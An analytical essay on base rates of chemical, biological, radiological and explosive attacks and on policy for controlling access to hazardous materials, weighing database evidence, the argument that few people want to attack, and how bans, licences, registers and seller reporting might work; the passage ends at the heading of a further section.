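# Base Rates of Rare Deliberate Attacks and Policy on Access to Hazardous Materials

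## How often hazardous materials are used in attacks

Hazardous materials are substances that can injure or kill many people if released deliberately or made into a weapon. They include poisons and corrosives, the ingredients of explosives, disease-causing organisms and their toxins, and radioactive sources. Specialists group most of these as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Some, such as military nerve agents, have no everyday use, and governments guard them closely. Many others are ordinary goods that factories, farms, laboratories and households buy for peaceful purposes.

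Deliberate attacks with hazardous materials are rare. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), an assessment of US strategy, calls CBRN terrorism "extremely rare" compared with terrorism as a whole. It also notes that toxic industrial chemicals are present everywhere in large volumes, are less tightly controlled than warfare agents, and were involved in at least 90 of roughly 200 recorded uses of chemicals by terrorists. How hard governments should make it to buy these materials depends on why attacks are so rare, even though the materials are widely available and a few people have shown that they can use them.

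### Rules on who may obtain a material

An access control is a rule on who may obtain a material. It can be a ban, a licence, a register of purchases, vetting of buyers, or a duty on sellers to report suspicious sales. The number of people affected varies widely. A ban on sales to the public stops nearly everyone from buying the material, while a duty to report barely affects legitimate buyers and requires sellers to watch for suspicious purchases.

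Several governments and international bodies worked on rules for access to hazardous materials in the second half of 2026. Most of these rules concerned precursor chemicals, which have ordinary uses but can also be used to make explosives or drugs. In September, China raised from 16 to 18 the number of precursors that require a permit for export to the United States, Mexico and Canada, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). A list of 41 applies to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. Exports of the same substances to other countries need no permit.

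The European Union is considering a broader mix of controls. In November, two committees of the European Parliament voted 85 to four in favour of draft rules on drug precursors (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade*, 2026). The draft would ban some precursors, with safeguards for legitimate research. It would also require suppliers of certain higher-risk chemicals to register, and online marketplaces to verify a seller's authorisation before a listing goes live.

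The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty against those weapons, takes a softer approach. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026) describes the organisation's new "Know Your Customer" guidance, which helps chemical companies check who is buying and recognise suspicious transactions. The guidance is "indicative", so it restricts access only where companies choose to apply it or national law requires them to.

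### The record of attacks

A base rate is how often a kind of event happens in a given population over a given period. Most base rates in this field come from two databases produced by START, a consortium of terrorism researchers led by the University of Maryland.

The Global Terrorism Database holds more than 200,000 attacks from 1970 onward. *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021) sorted 168,003 of them by weapon. Explosives accounted for 48.78 per cent, firearms for 26.77 per cent, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons for 0.2 per cent. A companion paper, *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021), found 390 CBRN attacks between 1970 and 2018. Of these, 347 were chemical (roughly seven a year worldwide), 31 biological, 12 radiological and none nuclear. The chemical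 attacks killed 921 people, the biological ones nine, and the radiological ones nobody.

In the study of weapon types, chemical attacks injured about 50 people on average, compared with about three for terrorist attacks of all kinds. The chemical average depends heavily on one event, the 1995 release of sarin on the Tokyo subway, which accounted for some 5,500 of the 13,361 injuries in the companion paper's chemical total. Excluding that attack lowers the average by about two-fifths.

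The yearly rate of chemical terrorism has varied widely. *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks* (DeLuca, Chai and colleagues, 2020) reports 6 attacks a year between 1970 and 2011 and 24.9 a year between 2011 and 2017. The wars in Syria and Iraq were behind much of the rise. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) reports a peak of 32 attacks in 2016 and a fall to three to five a year by 2020 and 2021. Any base rate therefore depends on the period chosen, and the rate for 2011 to 2017 is about four times the rate for 1970 to 2011.

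START's other collection, the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, begins in 1990 and includes plots, attempts to acquire a material and cases of possession, as well as attacks. The edition that ran through 2020 listed 565 events, in which 980 people died.

| Type of agent | Events | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 7,540 |
| Biological | 123 | 19 | 59 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 50 |
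| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The rows add up to slightly more than the totals because an event with two kinds of agent is counted under both. The nuclear events were attempts to obtain material, and none led to an attack.

Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a newer edition with 593 events up to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the other 309 ended before that stage. Chemical agents account for 83.5 per cent of the 284, and biological agents for about 10 per cent (28 cases). Binder could confirm deaths from the agent itself in only 65 attacks, and he puts the death toll at 546.

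Binder's database has more events but fewer deaths, most likely because the figure of 980 includes everyone who died in an event, even people killed by a bomb that carried the chemical, while Binder counts only deaths that the agent caused. He adds that 28 attacks lack usable information on deaths, so the true number is probably higher than 546. Totals from the Global Terrorism Database also fall under a stricter filter. Tin and Ciottone (2022), in *Chemical Agent Use in Terrorist Events*, kept only attacks in which a chemical was the primary weapon, which left 292 attacks and 284 deaths for 1970 to 2019. Their death toll is less than a third of the 921 that the broader search found in the same database, so the database can be cited correctly for either a high or a low total.

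### What the databases include and miss

The Global Terrorism Database includes an incident only if the attackers were "out the door", according to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021). Planning, reconnaissance and buying supplies do not qualify. This threshold is sensible for most research on terrorism, but it is awkward for studying access controls, because they take effect earlier. The database does not record cases where a shop refuses a sale and the buyer gives up, or where a seller's report leads police to a flat full of chemicals.

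The non-state actor database fills part of this gap by including foiled and abandoned plots. But it relies entirely on public sources, and the news rarely covers someone who considers an attack and drops the idea because the material is hard to get. Binder knows of only 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned. In 12 of those cases, they went on to plan an attack with conventional weapons, so abandoning such a plot does not always remove the danger.

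Criminal cases are a larger omission. START's terrorism data exclude acts committed only for profit, and Our World in Data's *Share of deaths from terrorism* points out that they also exclude personal disputes and most US school shootings. The National Academies believe that purely criminal uses of chemicals, such as poisoning a business rival, outnumber ideological ones. START has begun a separate criminal database, and its trial version has 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, with at least 64 deaths. In START's files on individual attackers, which go back to 1932, Binder identifies 12 individuals whose plots each killed five or more people, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had a criminal motive. A rule on sales applies to buyers whatever their motive, so a base rate that covers only terrorists will understate what the rule might prevent.

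Insurgencies raise the count. At least 122 of Binder's 284 attacks and attempts, or 43 per cent, took place during active insurgencies, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sri Lanka. Since 2021 every recorded attack has occurred in Ukraine or Russia. An armed movement that holds territory and can seize industrial stock does not depend on what shops will sell, so its attacks are weak evidence of what would happen if a peaceful country relaxed its rules. Without the insurgencies, at most 162 attacks and attempts remain over 35 years, fewer than five a year worldwide.

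Hoaxes and false alarms make these attacks harder to count. The Global Terrorism Database includes immediate threats of violence as well as actual violence, and not every entry involves a confirmed agent. Tin, Granholm and colleagues found 31 biological attacks, and in 20 of them anthrax "was used or suspected".

The counts also depend on who reports events and how the data are collected. Of the 24 events that Chinese authorities disclosed for 1990 to 2024, 22 occurred in 1998 and involved the same group. The United States has more recorded events than any other country, and Binder suspects the cause is its open courts and busy press, as he does with the files on individuals. The original records for 1993 were lost before START compiled the Global Terrorism Database, so START leaves that year out. START also warns that changes in data collection in 1998, 2008 and 2012 may explain part of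 the difference between periods. The 2012 change came close to the start of the sharp rise that DeLuca and colleagues describe, so better searching may account for some of that rise.

Even so, ideological attacks using hazardous materials are rare. In both databases, they average fewer than ten a year worldwide, with occasional peaks of thirty or more. Nobody has yet counted criminal attacks well enough to say whether they are rare too.

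### Why the count does not reveal what controls achieve

A simple identity helps to show what a low count can and cannot mean:

**attacks per year = people with access × share who try × share who succeed**

The middle term, inclination, is the share of people with access who would try to attack in a given year. The product of the three terms can be small because any one of them is small, and access controls can act on each. A ban cuts the number of people with access. Vetting is meant to exclude the people most likely to try. A duty to report suspicious sales gives police a chance to step in, which lowers the share of attackers who succeed.

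The databases roughly measure the left-hand side of the identity but provide much less information about the right-hand side. For example, the measured share of attackers who succeed depends on when a database starts counting. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found that about 78 per cent of chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database were successful, but that database starts counting when the attackers set out. In the non-state actor database, which starts with the plot, fewer than half of the events got as far as an attempt. Both figures would be lower if undiscovered plots could be counted. Inclination is even harder to observe, so estimates of it have to draw on other evidence, such as studies of the attackers.

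To judge a rule, a government needs to know its counterfactual effect, which is the number of attacks that would happen without the rule minus the number that happen with it. This can differ greatly from the number of attacks observed. Suppose that two countries, A and B, would each have ten million people with access to a certain chemical without any rule, and that licensing cuts this to one million in each. Each year, one licence holder in a million attempts an attack, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Each country therefore sees an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade.

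Suppose both countries abolish the licence. In country A, the nine million people who lacked one add only one attempt every ten years, and attacks rise from 0.1 to 0.11 a year. In country B, the nine million are as inclined to attack as the licence holders were, so they add nine attempts a year, and attacks rise to 1.0 a year.

| | Either country, with the licence | Country A, without it | Country B, without it |
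|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 1 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share who try in a year | 1 in 1 million | 0.11 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Share who succeed | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Attacks per year | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| Attacks the licence prevents per year | – | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The licence prevents one attack a century in country A and nine attacks a decade in country B. In country A, it does so by keeping nine million people from a product they could have used. While the licence is in force, the two countries have the same number of attacks, the same number of attempts and the same success rate. They differ only in how inclined the excluded people are to carry out attacks, and nobody can observe that while the licence excludes them.

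Even a thousand years of perfect records from the licensing period would not distinguish A from B. Real records are also short. A country that averages one attack a decade can easily go ten or twenty years without any, so its officials have to guess at the base rate as well as the effect of the rule.

People interpret the same low count in three ways. Some think that very few people want to attack with hazardous materials, so most countries resemble A and strict controls add too little safety to justify the burden. Others think that the controls themselves keep attacks rare, as in B, and that a government that relaxed them would soon see more attacks. A third group thinks the record is too short to support either conclusion, because past attacks may understate the danger and one very large attack could do more harm than all the others in the databases combined.

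## The view that few people want to attack

People who think that inclination is low usually begin with weapons that no rule on hazardous materials would touch. Almost any adult can get hold of a car or a kitchen knife and find a crowd. If many people wanted to kill strangers, such attacks would happen constantly, and they do not. In steps, the argument is:

1. Simple means of killing strangers are open to almost everyone.
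2. Access controls leave most of those means untouched.
3. Attacks are rare all the same.
4. So something other than access limits the number of attacks.

Defenders of the view go on to argue that attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out, so tighter rules on materials would prevent very little.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The sociologist Charles Kurzman gives evidence for the third in *Why Is It So Hard to Find a Suicide Bomber These Days?* (2011). Islamist groups had urged followers for years to carry out attacks by everyday means, and a 2006 online manual listed 14 of them. Yet among several million Muslims in the United States, Kurzman found one person who had driven a car into a crowd for the cause, and two possible imitators. His book *The Missing Martyrs* (2011) makes the same case in more detail.

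The pattern extends beyond one ideology. In *Politically Motivated Killers*, Nowrasteh (2026) counted 208 terrorists who killed someone on US soil between 1975 and 2025, about four a year. They killed 3,577 people, roughly 0.35 per cent of all murder victims in the period.

Recent years look much the same. After a truck attack in New Orleans killed 14 people in January 2025, CSIS's *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States* still concluded that the threat was "not resurgent". The ADL, an American civil rights group, counted eight Islamist incidents in the United States in 2024, five in 2025 and five more by early September 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic, because the State Department now lists more than fifty Salafi-jihadist groups, five times as many as in 2001. But the number of groups worldwide is a poor guide to how many people in any one country are ready to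 attack it.

### Why so few attacks happen

The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* (Schneier on Security) in May 2010, days after a car bomb failed in Times Square. He argues that attacks are rare because they are harder to carry out than films suggest, there are few terrorists, and small attacks do not serve terrorists' aims.

The low-inclination view rests mainly on the scarcity of terrorists, and its most persistent advocate is the political scientist John Mueller. In *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?* (2006), he noted that intelligence estimates in 2002 put as many as 5,000 al-Qaida members and supporters in the United States, but that by 2005 the FBI had not found one true sleeper cell. He argued that almost no terrorists lived in the country and that few abroad had "the means or the inclination" to strike it. His position has not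 softened. *Vita and Bibliography of John Mueller* (2026) lists a forthcoming chapter that describes the threat as "overblown and more manageable than suspected".

Mueller also answered officials who credited the new security measures for the lack of attacks. He wrote that the United States had suffered no attacks in the five years before September 2001 either, when it was doing far less to protect itself. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the earlier period ends just before the deadliest terrorist attack in history. The later period also includes a fatal shooting at Los Angeles airport in 2002, which is listed in a catalogue Mueller himself later edited. His better argument is that one or two people with a simple weapon can terrorise a city, so protective measures would have to be nearly perfect to explain why there were so few attacks.

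Mueller and Stewart, in *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012), doubt that there are many plots the public never hears about. Police usually publicise the plots they break up, and when a Washington Post reporter asked intelligence officials for even general descriptions of secret successes, she received none. If there were many capable plotters in hiding, some should also have attacked in the months after September 2001, before the new security measures took effect.

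In RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017), the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins used opinion polls to estimate that about 60,000 men in the United States sympathised with violent jihadists. Over nearly 16 years, 25 homegrown jihadists carried out attacks. That is roughly one sympathiser in 2,400, or 0.04 per cent (the article prints a figure a hundred times smaller, apparently by mistake). Jenkins also says that the authorities stopped more than three-quarters of plots. If those plots involved about as many people each, at least four times as many people tried to attack, or at least one sympathiser in 600. Policing therefore explains a good part of the low number of attacks, but very few people tried, even among declared sympathisers.

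Schneier describes terrorism as publicity meant to frighten the victims' side and impress supporters who might give money. After September 2001, he argued, only something spectacular would impress them. In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the essayist Gwern makes a more general argument about what terrorists want, based on how they behave. Many spend heavily, prepare badly and choose difficult, showy methods when easier ones would kill more people. In one database of more than 19,000 attacks from 1968 to 2004, only about 35 per cent injured anybody. Stupidity might explain one group's poor choices but is unlikely to explain those of nearly every group, so Gwern concludes that killing is not most terrorists' main aim. He thinks the attraction is largely social, and that a patient and efficient campaign would "spoil the fun". He argues that everyone else also has destructive power within reach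 but doesn't use it because they would lose the ordinary life they value.

Terrorism also seems to be a bad way to get political results. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, Gwern's companion essay, quotes statistical research that found governments less likely to make concessions when attackers hurt civilians. Someone with a real political programme therefore has reason to use other methods.

Events since 2010 count against Schneier's idea that small attacks were rare because they were not worth the trouble. Jenkins describes how, by 2017, both al-Qaida and the Islamic State were urging followers to attack with whatever was at hand, and the Islamic State promised membership to anyone who did. The organisations now wanted small attacks but still got few of them, which supports the simpler explanation that volunteers are scarce.

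A different kind of explanation for the rarity of attacks is that terrorism is difficult. Schneier thinks the attack itself is the easy part, while assembling people, a plan and materials without a mistake is hard. The economist Thomas Schelling had made a similar argument long before the debate over September 2001. Schelling (1991), in *What purposes can “international terrorism” serve?*, considered only political terrorism across borders, leaving out civil wars and state terror. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Thomas C. Schelling on why international terrorism is so rare* (2015) reproduces, he conjectured that "quite ordinary individuals" could manage a single act but that a sustained campaign needs an organisation. A secret organisation large enough for the job is vulnerable to defectors and infiltrators, and even asking for money is risky. Schelling suspected that capable people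 see how seldom terrorism succeeds and decline to take part, which makes further failure more likely.

The American cases fit this picture. Mueller and Stewart reviewed 50 cases since September 2001 in which Islamist extremists targeted, or seemed to target, the United States. They classified only seven as attacks or attempts, and 24 as plots that the authorities had essentially created or given major help. The case studies are full of words such as "incompetent", "muddled" and "dopey". No one in the 50 cases set off even a primitive bomb in the country.

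### What follows for rules on materials

If would-be attackers are this rare, almost everyone affected by a rule that applies to all buyers will be someone who meant no harm. Suppose that ten million people buy a certain chemical each year and ten of them plan an attack. A vetting scheme that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would turn away about 100,000 lawful buyers, or roughly 11,000 for each attacker caught. A more accurate test would help, but with so few attackers among so many buyers, even a small error rate flags many innocent people.

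Mueller reports that in its screening after September 2001, the US government fingerprinted and registered some 80,000 Arab and Muslim immigrants, called in another 8,000 for interviews and imprisoned more than 5,000 foreign nationals. He cites the law professor David Cole as saying that none of this led to a conviction for a terrorist crime. The Cato Institute's *A Minuscule Possibility* (2024) makes a similar point about the border, where patrols caught more than 360 people on the terrorism watchlist after October 2020. None of them had carried out an attack, and prosecutors had accused none of planning one. Convictions are an incomplete measure because they don't count people whom the screening deterred. Still, Mueller concluded that the whole apparatus might be "persecuting some, spying on many, inconveniencing most, and taxing all" to fight an enemy that scarcely existed. He and Stewart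 later calculated the costs formally.

For hazardous materials, the objection is strongest against bans and licensing rules for products with many ordinary users. It is much weaker against a duty to report suspicious sales, or against strict rules for a material that only a few laboratories need.

### Where the inference stops

The argument from unused easy means shows that access to simple means cannot be what limits the number of attacks, because nearly everyone already has it. But more destructive means might still be used if they were as easy to get.

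The argument counts attacks and so overlooks that a rule on materials may work by reducing the harm each attack does. In Kurzman's opening example, the man who drove into a crowd of students in North Carolina in 2006 had first wanted a handgun, but gave up on the permit when he learned that three friends would have to vouch for his character. He injured nine people and killed none. The permit rule did not prevent an attack, but it may well have saved lives by leading him to use another weapon. Jenkins puts the average death toll of jihadist attacks in the United States at about five, so 20 such attacks kill about 100 people. If one of the 20 attackers obtained something that killed 100, the total would rise to about 195, even though no more people wanted to attack.

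Another problem is that one of the explanations, Schneier's point about difficulty, concerns ability rather than desire. The 50 cases that Mueller and Stewart collected include plenty of people who wanted to attack but lacked the competence. If difficulty prevents many attacks, making them easier could matter a good deal. Schelling's feedback adds to the effect, because inclination depends on the chance of success. Suppose that looser rules double the share of attempts that succeed. Successful attacks would double if the number of attempts stayed the same, and quadruple if the better odds also drew in twice as many people.

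Attackers who ignore easy methods may still try hard ones. Gwern describes terrorists as preferring elaborate and dramatic attacks, and Schneier describes them as wanting a spectacle. Such people might pass over a kitchen knife and still be tempted by a chemical weapon. Explosives are popular in the global record even though simpler weapons are easier to find, which gives this worry some support.

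The number of people who want to attack can also change. Mueller and Stewart cite Jenkins's figure of 60 to 70 terrorist incidents a year in the United States in the 1970s, most of them bombings, to show how feeble later plotters were. The figure also shows that a country can have many more willing and capable bombers than it has now, and a rule designed for quiet years may have to last into more violent ones. The evidence also mostly leaves out ordinary criminals. Nowrasteh puts an American's yearly chance of dying in an ordinary homicide at about one in 14,000, some 284 times the risk from terrorism. Most of those killers want one particular person dead and have no use for a hazardous material, but a few are poisoners who do.

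Defenders of the view that few people want to attack can accept that difficulty matters and still keep their conclusion. They can argue that a plotter who cannot make a simple bomb is unlikely to manage anything harder just because a shop sells the ingredients, so lack of skill would stop most attackers even without the access rule. This reply is good for materials that take skill to use but poor for those that are dangerous as sold.

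They also point to a long list of failed warnings. A Cato Institute article of 2024 recalls that John Negroponte, then US ambassador to the United Nations, saw "a high probability" in 2003 that al-Qaida would attempt a CBRN attack within two years. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison thought a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade more likely than not. Neither happened. About 125 Islamist plots against the United States in the two decades after September 2001 led to about 100 deaths. These failures discredit the forecasts and the confidence behind them, but they do not show how attackers would behave under looser rules, which nobody was forecasting. *A Minuscule Possibility* concludes from this record that the government should not do much more against terrorism than it does, and perhaps should do less, but "should not do nothing".

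Their best reply is that terrorists also seldom use toxic industrial chemicals, even though these are common, so the pattern is not limited to crude means such as cars and knives. This is evidence that relaxing the rules on similar chemicals, or declining to tighten them, would change little. The same conclusion does not follow for materials that governments already guard closely, because the non-use of those materials was observed while the controls were in force.

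## The view that controls on materials keep attacks rare

Defenders of access controls usually start with homemade explosives, because attackers seek them out. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), written in support of stricter EU rules on precursor chemicals, says that terrorists used homemade explosives in the vast majority of attacks in the EU, including those in Madrid in 2004, London in 2005 and Manchester in 2017. If bombers depend on chemicals from ordinary shops, making those chemicals harder to buy should lead to fewer or less effective bombs.

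The Commission's figures make the threat from homemade explosives look larger than it is. The Commission counts at least 195 deaths in four attacks involving these explosives between November 2015 and May 2017, but about two-thirds of those people died in Paris, where gunmen did most of the killing. Still, bombs alone killed dozens of people in Brussels and Manchester.

American officials make a similar case for protecting chemicals where they are stored. In *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, Murray (2023) called the lapse of the federal chemical security programme a gap "too great to ignore" and noted that the programme's staff vetting had found more than ten people with possible terrorist ties.

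### Four ways a control could work

The simplest mechanism is denial, which stops a would-be attacker from getting the material at all. EU rules bar the general public from buying certain precursors above set concentrations, unless a member state chooses to license buyers. Stricter rules that took effect in 2021 require governments to screen applicants, including for a criminal record, before issuing a licence. EUbusiness describes the aim as "denying terrorists the means to act". Denial works best when every seller applies the rule, since a buyer refused in one place can try another.

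A control can also add delay and effort. Someone with a half-formed plan may lose interest if the purchase requires an application, a wait and an awkward conversation. Even moving a product behind the counter means the buyer has to ask for it. The 32 abandoned plots in Binder's study show that some people give up, although trouble getting the material is only one possible reason. It is not known how much difficulty it takes to make someone give up, and the 2018 National Academies study of explosives precursors listed this among the questions that still need research.

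Other attackers will carry on with a weaker substitute, as Kurzman's driver did when he could not get a handgun. Suppose that ten attackers would each have killed 20 people with a certain material. A control stops two of them, and the other eight switch to something that kills five people each. Deaths fall from 200 to 40. Stopping two attacks saves 40 lives, and the switch to weaker means saves another 120, so anyone who judges the control by the number of attacks will miss three-quarters of the benefit. But attackers can also switch to something deadlier. If the substitute killed more than 25 people per attack, the eight remaining attackers would kill more people than the original ten would have.

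Fourth, controls can expose a plot. A purchase can leave a record, or a seller can become suspicious and call the police, who may then find the rest of it. This can stop an attack even when the buyer gets the material, if the police act in time. It also depends on people buying through legal channels, so a rule that closes those channels leaves the police with less information.

### Plots that sellers helped to expose

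The clearest example is the case of Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012), a chemical supplier reported a suspicious order to the FBI on 1 February 2011. The freight company due to hold the delivery also called the police, and CBS News' *Saudi gets life in prison in U.S. bomb plot* reports that both alerts came on the same day.

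The supplier's questions frustrated Aldawsari, who cancelled the order and placed another with a different company. Agents who searched his flat and computer found a list of targets and a journal in which he said he had planned an attack for years. They arrested him on 23 February, about three weeks after the supplier's report. A jury convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and he received a life sentence.

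In *United States of America v. Khalid Ali-M. Aldawsari* (Davis 2014), the appeals court upheld Aldawsari's conviction. The judge noted that he had come to the United States to study chemical engineering and had spent several months acquiring nearly all the chemicals he needed for a bomb. He is therefore harder to dismiss as a bungler, like many of the people in Mueller and Stewart's case studies, although nobody knows whether he could have built a bomb that worked.

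The case is good evidence for exposure and poor evidence for the other mechanisms. Delay did not end the plan, because Aldawsari turned to another seller. Denial had already failed for two other chemicals, which he had bought without trouble in December 2010. The case is also weak evidence for bans or licences, because it was alert employees who stopped him. The federal prosecutor said that without them he "may well have gone undetected".

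His earlier purchases show why it helps to have several sellers on the lookout. If each seller has a chance *p* of reporting a dangerous buyer, and a plot requires *n* purchases, the chance of at least one report is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each seller has a one-in-five chance of exposing a plot, a plot that needs four purchases has a 59 per cent chance of exposure, compared with 20 per cent if only one of the four sellers is watching. The 59 per cent figure assumes that the sellers' judgements are independent. A buyer who seems plausible to one seller will probably seem plausible to the next, so the real gain from having all four watch is smaller.

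A German case is more ambiguous. A shop told the police that a couple from a town near Frankfurt had bought chemicals that could be used in homemade bombs. The police arrested the two in April 2015 and said the couple had given false details during the purchase. DW's *German bombmaker sentenced over illegal arms* (2016) reports that officers found a pipe bomb, an assault rifle and ammunition at their home. Officials cancelled a large cycling race because of unconfirmed information that the couple had been scouting the route. The wife said they had bought the chemicals to remove mould, and the police soon released her. The court sentenced her husband to two and a half years for weapons and forgery offences, but found too little evidence that he had considered an attack.

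Someone who counts foiled plots could include this case or leave it out. The shop's report led to the removal of dangerous weapons from a man with reported links to extremists, but it may not have prevented an attack. Counting every such case as a foiled plot will credit reporting with preventing attacks that nobody had planned.

A purchase can expose a plot even if the seller doesn't report it. The Taipei Times (2020) describes a couple in Germany who bought the raw material for a toxin online and made a small amount of the toxin. According to German media, the CIA noticed the size of the order and tipped off the authorities. However, the warning came after the couple had obtained the material.

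### How the National Academies compared the options

*Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a National Academies study for the US Department of Homeland Security, is the most careful attempt to weigh these mechanisms against each other. Its committee looked only at precursor chemicals and did not assume that new controls were necessary. It also warned against making policy straight after an attack, when fear leads people to neglect probabilities and overestimate what preventive measures can achieve.

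The National Academies' *Assessing Possible Control Strategies* (2018), a chapter of that study, compares a ban on sales to non-commercial buyers, a licence for those buyers, and a register that they would sign after showing identification. It gives all three the same supporting measures, such as training for shop staff, inspections and a right to refuse suspicious sales, so that any difference in the rankings would come from the control itself.

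| | Ban | Licence | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping chemicals from attackers | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Tracking and linking suspicious purchases | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Early warning from vetting | No | Yes | No |
| Cost of running the scheme | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
| Cost of law enforcement | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Lost sales and lawful use | Highest | Middle | Lowest |

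A ban restricts access most, but it leaves investigators the fewest transactions to examine. Licensing provides the best information because officials learn who the buyers are and perhaps why they want the chemical. Licensing is at least as good as a register on every benefit the committee considered, but a register costs less to run and restricts lawful buyers less.

The committee also examined a fourth approach, which it called "business as usual plus". This approach would impose no new restrictions but would add outreach, training, reporting and better records to the existing rules. The committee thought it could improve security somewhat, but did not rank it against the other three.

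The committee ranked a ban first because a stricter rule should logically block more buyers. It could not say how many more purchases a ban would block than a licence, or whether the difference would be worth the lost sales, and it did not try to estimate how many bombings or deaths would be prevented. Its comparison therefore helps a government choose between controls, but it is not evidence that controls keep attacks rare.

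Controls may lead attackers to switch to other methods, which complicates the choice further. The committee thought a ban might be the hardest control to get around and therefore the most likely to cause such a switch. It could not tell whether the other methods would be more or less deadly.

In the closing chapter of the National Academies' *Potential Approaches to Restricting Malicious Actors' Access to Precursor Chemicals* (2018), the committee reported that it "could not identify a dominant option", but it advised governments to cover several chemicals at once, since attackers can switch when a rule covers only one, as they had done in Northern Ireland. It also advised them to concentrate on retail sales, especially online, and to give more support to voluntary programmes. It asked the Department of Homeland Security for a more rigorous analysis that would quantify the trade-offs where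 possible.

The committee made only modest claims about what these measures could achieve. In most recorded explosives incidents in the United States, the perpetrators used commercial explosives, gunpowder or fireworks material, which a rule on precursors would not affect.

### Why a working control leaves little trace

Three of the four mechanisms leave almost no evidence when they succeed. The databases omit people who give up after a refused sale or lose interest while waiting for a licence. If an attacker switches to a weaker weapon, the databases include the attack, but it looks like a failure of the control. Only exposure regularly leaves a public record, through an arrest and a trial.

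Attacks that controls fail to prevent are widely reported, but plots that people abandon early because of controls may never be recorded. Defenders of controls can therefore fairly object that comparing foiled plots with completed attacks understates how well controls work. If controls mostly worked by discouraging people early, there would be few court cases like Aldawsari's.

Attacks would also be rare if controls did nothing and few people wanted to attack. The National Academies point out that the absence of an attack may mean that the control worked, that attacks are rare anyway, or that the attackers chose another course. Officials who have to justify a rule face the same difficulty. In its assessment of a ban on public use of certain chemicals, the UK government said that the risk of misuse had fallen but that the probability of an attack was "extremely difficult to estimate", and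 it put no figure on the benefits.

The lack of a trace also makes the claim hard to refute. If no attack occurs, defenders can credit the control, and if one does occur, they can say the control was too weak. EU lawmakers made both arguments in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), writing that the earlier rules had "contributed to reducing the threat" and that they had "not adequately prevented criminals" from acquiring precursors. Both statements can be true, but a defender who would treat any outcome as a reason for controls is not using outcomes as evidence.

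### Telling a working control from an idle one

The strong version of this view is that controls are the main reason attacks are rare. For explosives precursors, this is hard to reconcile with the period before the EU rules of 2013. According to the European Commission, only three member states had laws specifically on explosives precursors before then, and the public could easily buy them, even in high concentrations. Yet the Commission also reports that attacks with explosives in the EU declined from the late 1990s until 2012. Since the chemicals were easy to get in most of the EU throughout that decline, something other than controls must account for most of it.

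The United States is a similar case. In 2018 the National Academies found that retail sales had little oversight and that all the chemicals in their highest-priority group were available online. Even so, the country had not had a major vehicle bombing since the 1990s. Federal rules on large storage sites may have helped, but they did not stop people from buying smaller amounts in shops.

Both comparisons are consistent with a weaker version of this view, that controls prevent some attacks or make them less deadly. They also don't rule out the strong version for military nerve agents and other materials that governments have always guarded closely, because there is no period of open sale to compare with.

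The weaker version can be tested one mechanism at a time. Denial requires sellers to apply the rule, and inspectors can check this by sending test buyers into shops, as the United Kingdom does. If the test buyers routinely succeed, the control isn't blocking purchases and can't explain a year with few attacks. The Commission made a similar judgment about registers when it argued for its 2018 proposal, saying that registering a transaction "does not deter or prevent criminals" from acquiring precursors (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209*, 2018). A register might still help investigators afterwards.

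If a control works by pushing attackers toward weaker substitutes, they should use the restricted material less and other materials more, and the average attack should do less harm. If only the first two changes appear, the control has changed which materials attackers use without making anyone safer.

The most useful measure of how well controls expose plotters would be the share of convicted plotters whom a seller had reported before their arrest. The total number of reports is a poor guide because it rises whenever sellers become more nervous. According to the EU Monitor text, reports of suspicious transactions, thefts and disappearances increased after the 2013 rules, but the increase could reflect greater awareness, more plotting or both.

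Even a control that passes the test-buyer check may be unnecessary. In country A of the earlier example, every shop could obey the licensing law and the licence would still prevent only one attack a century, because so few of the excluded people want to attack. To tell country A from country B, researchers need evidence about the people the rule turns away. They could count how many people who were refused a licence or blocked from buying later planned violence or tried to get the material elsewhere. A rate no higher than among the general public would suggest that the rule mostly stops harmless buyers. A much higher rate would show that it reaches dangerous people, although some might have been stopped anyway.

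Little of this evidence is public. The European Commission found that accurate statistics on licences and suspicious transactions were rarely available, so it had to judge the effect of the 2013 rules mainly by qualitative methods. A survey sent to 273 businesses and trade bodies drew 24 answers. The Commission also withheld details of incidents, saying they might expose weaknesses or harm investigations. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the strongest evidence for the controls. The National Academies suggested letting researchers analyse the sensitive data under restrictions and having other cleared experts review their work.

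## The view that past attacks understate the danger

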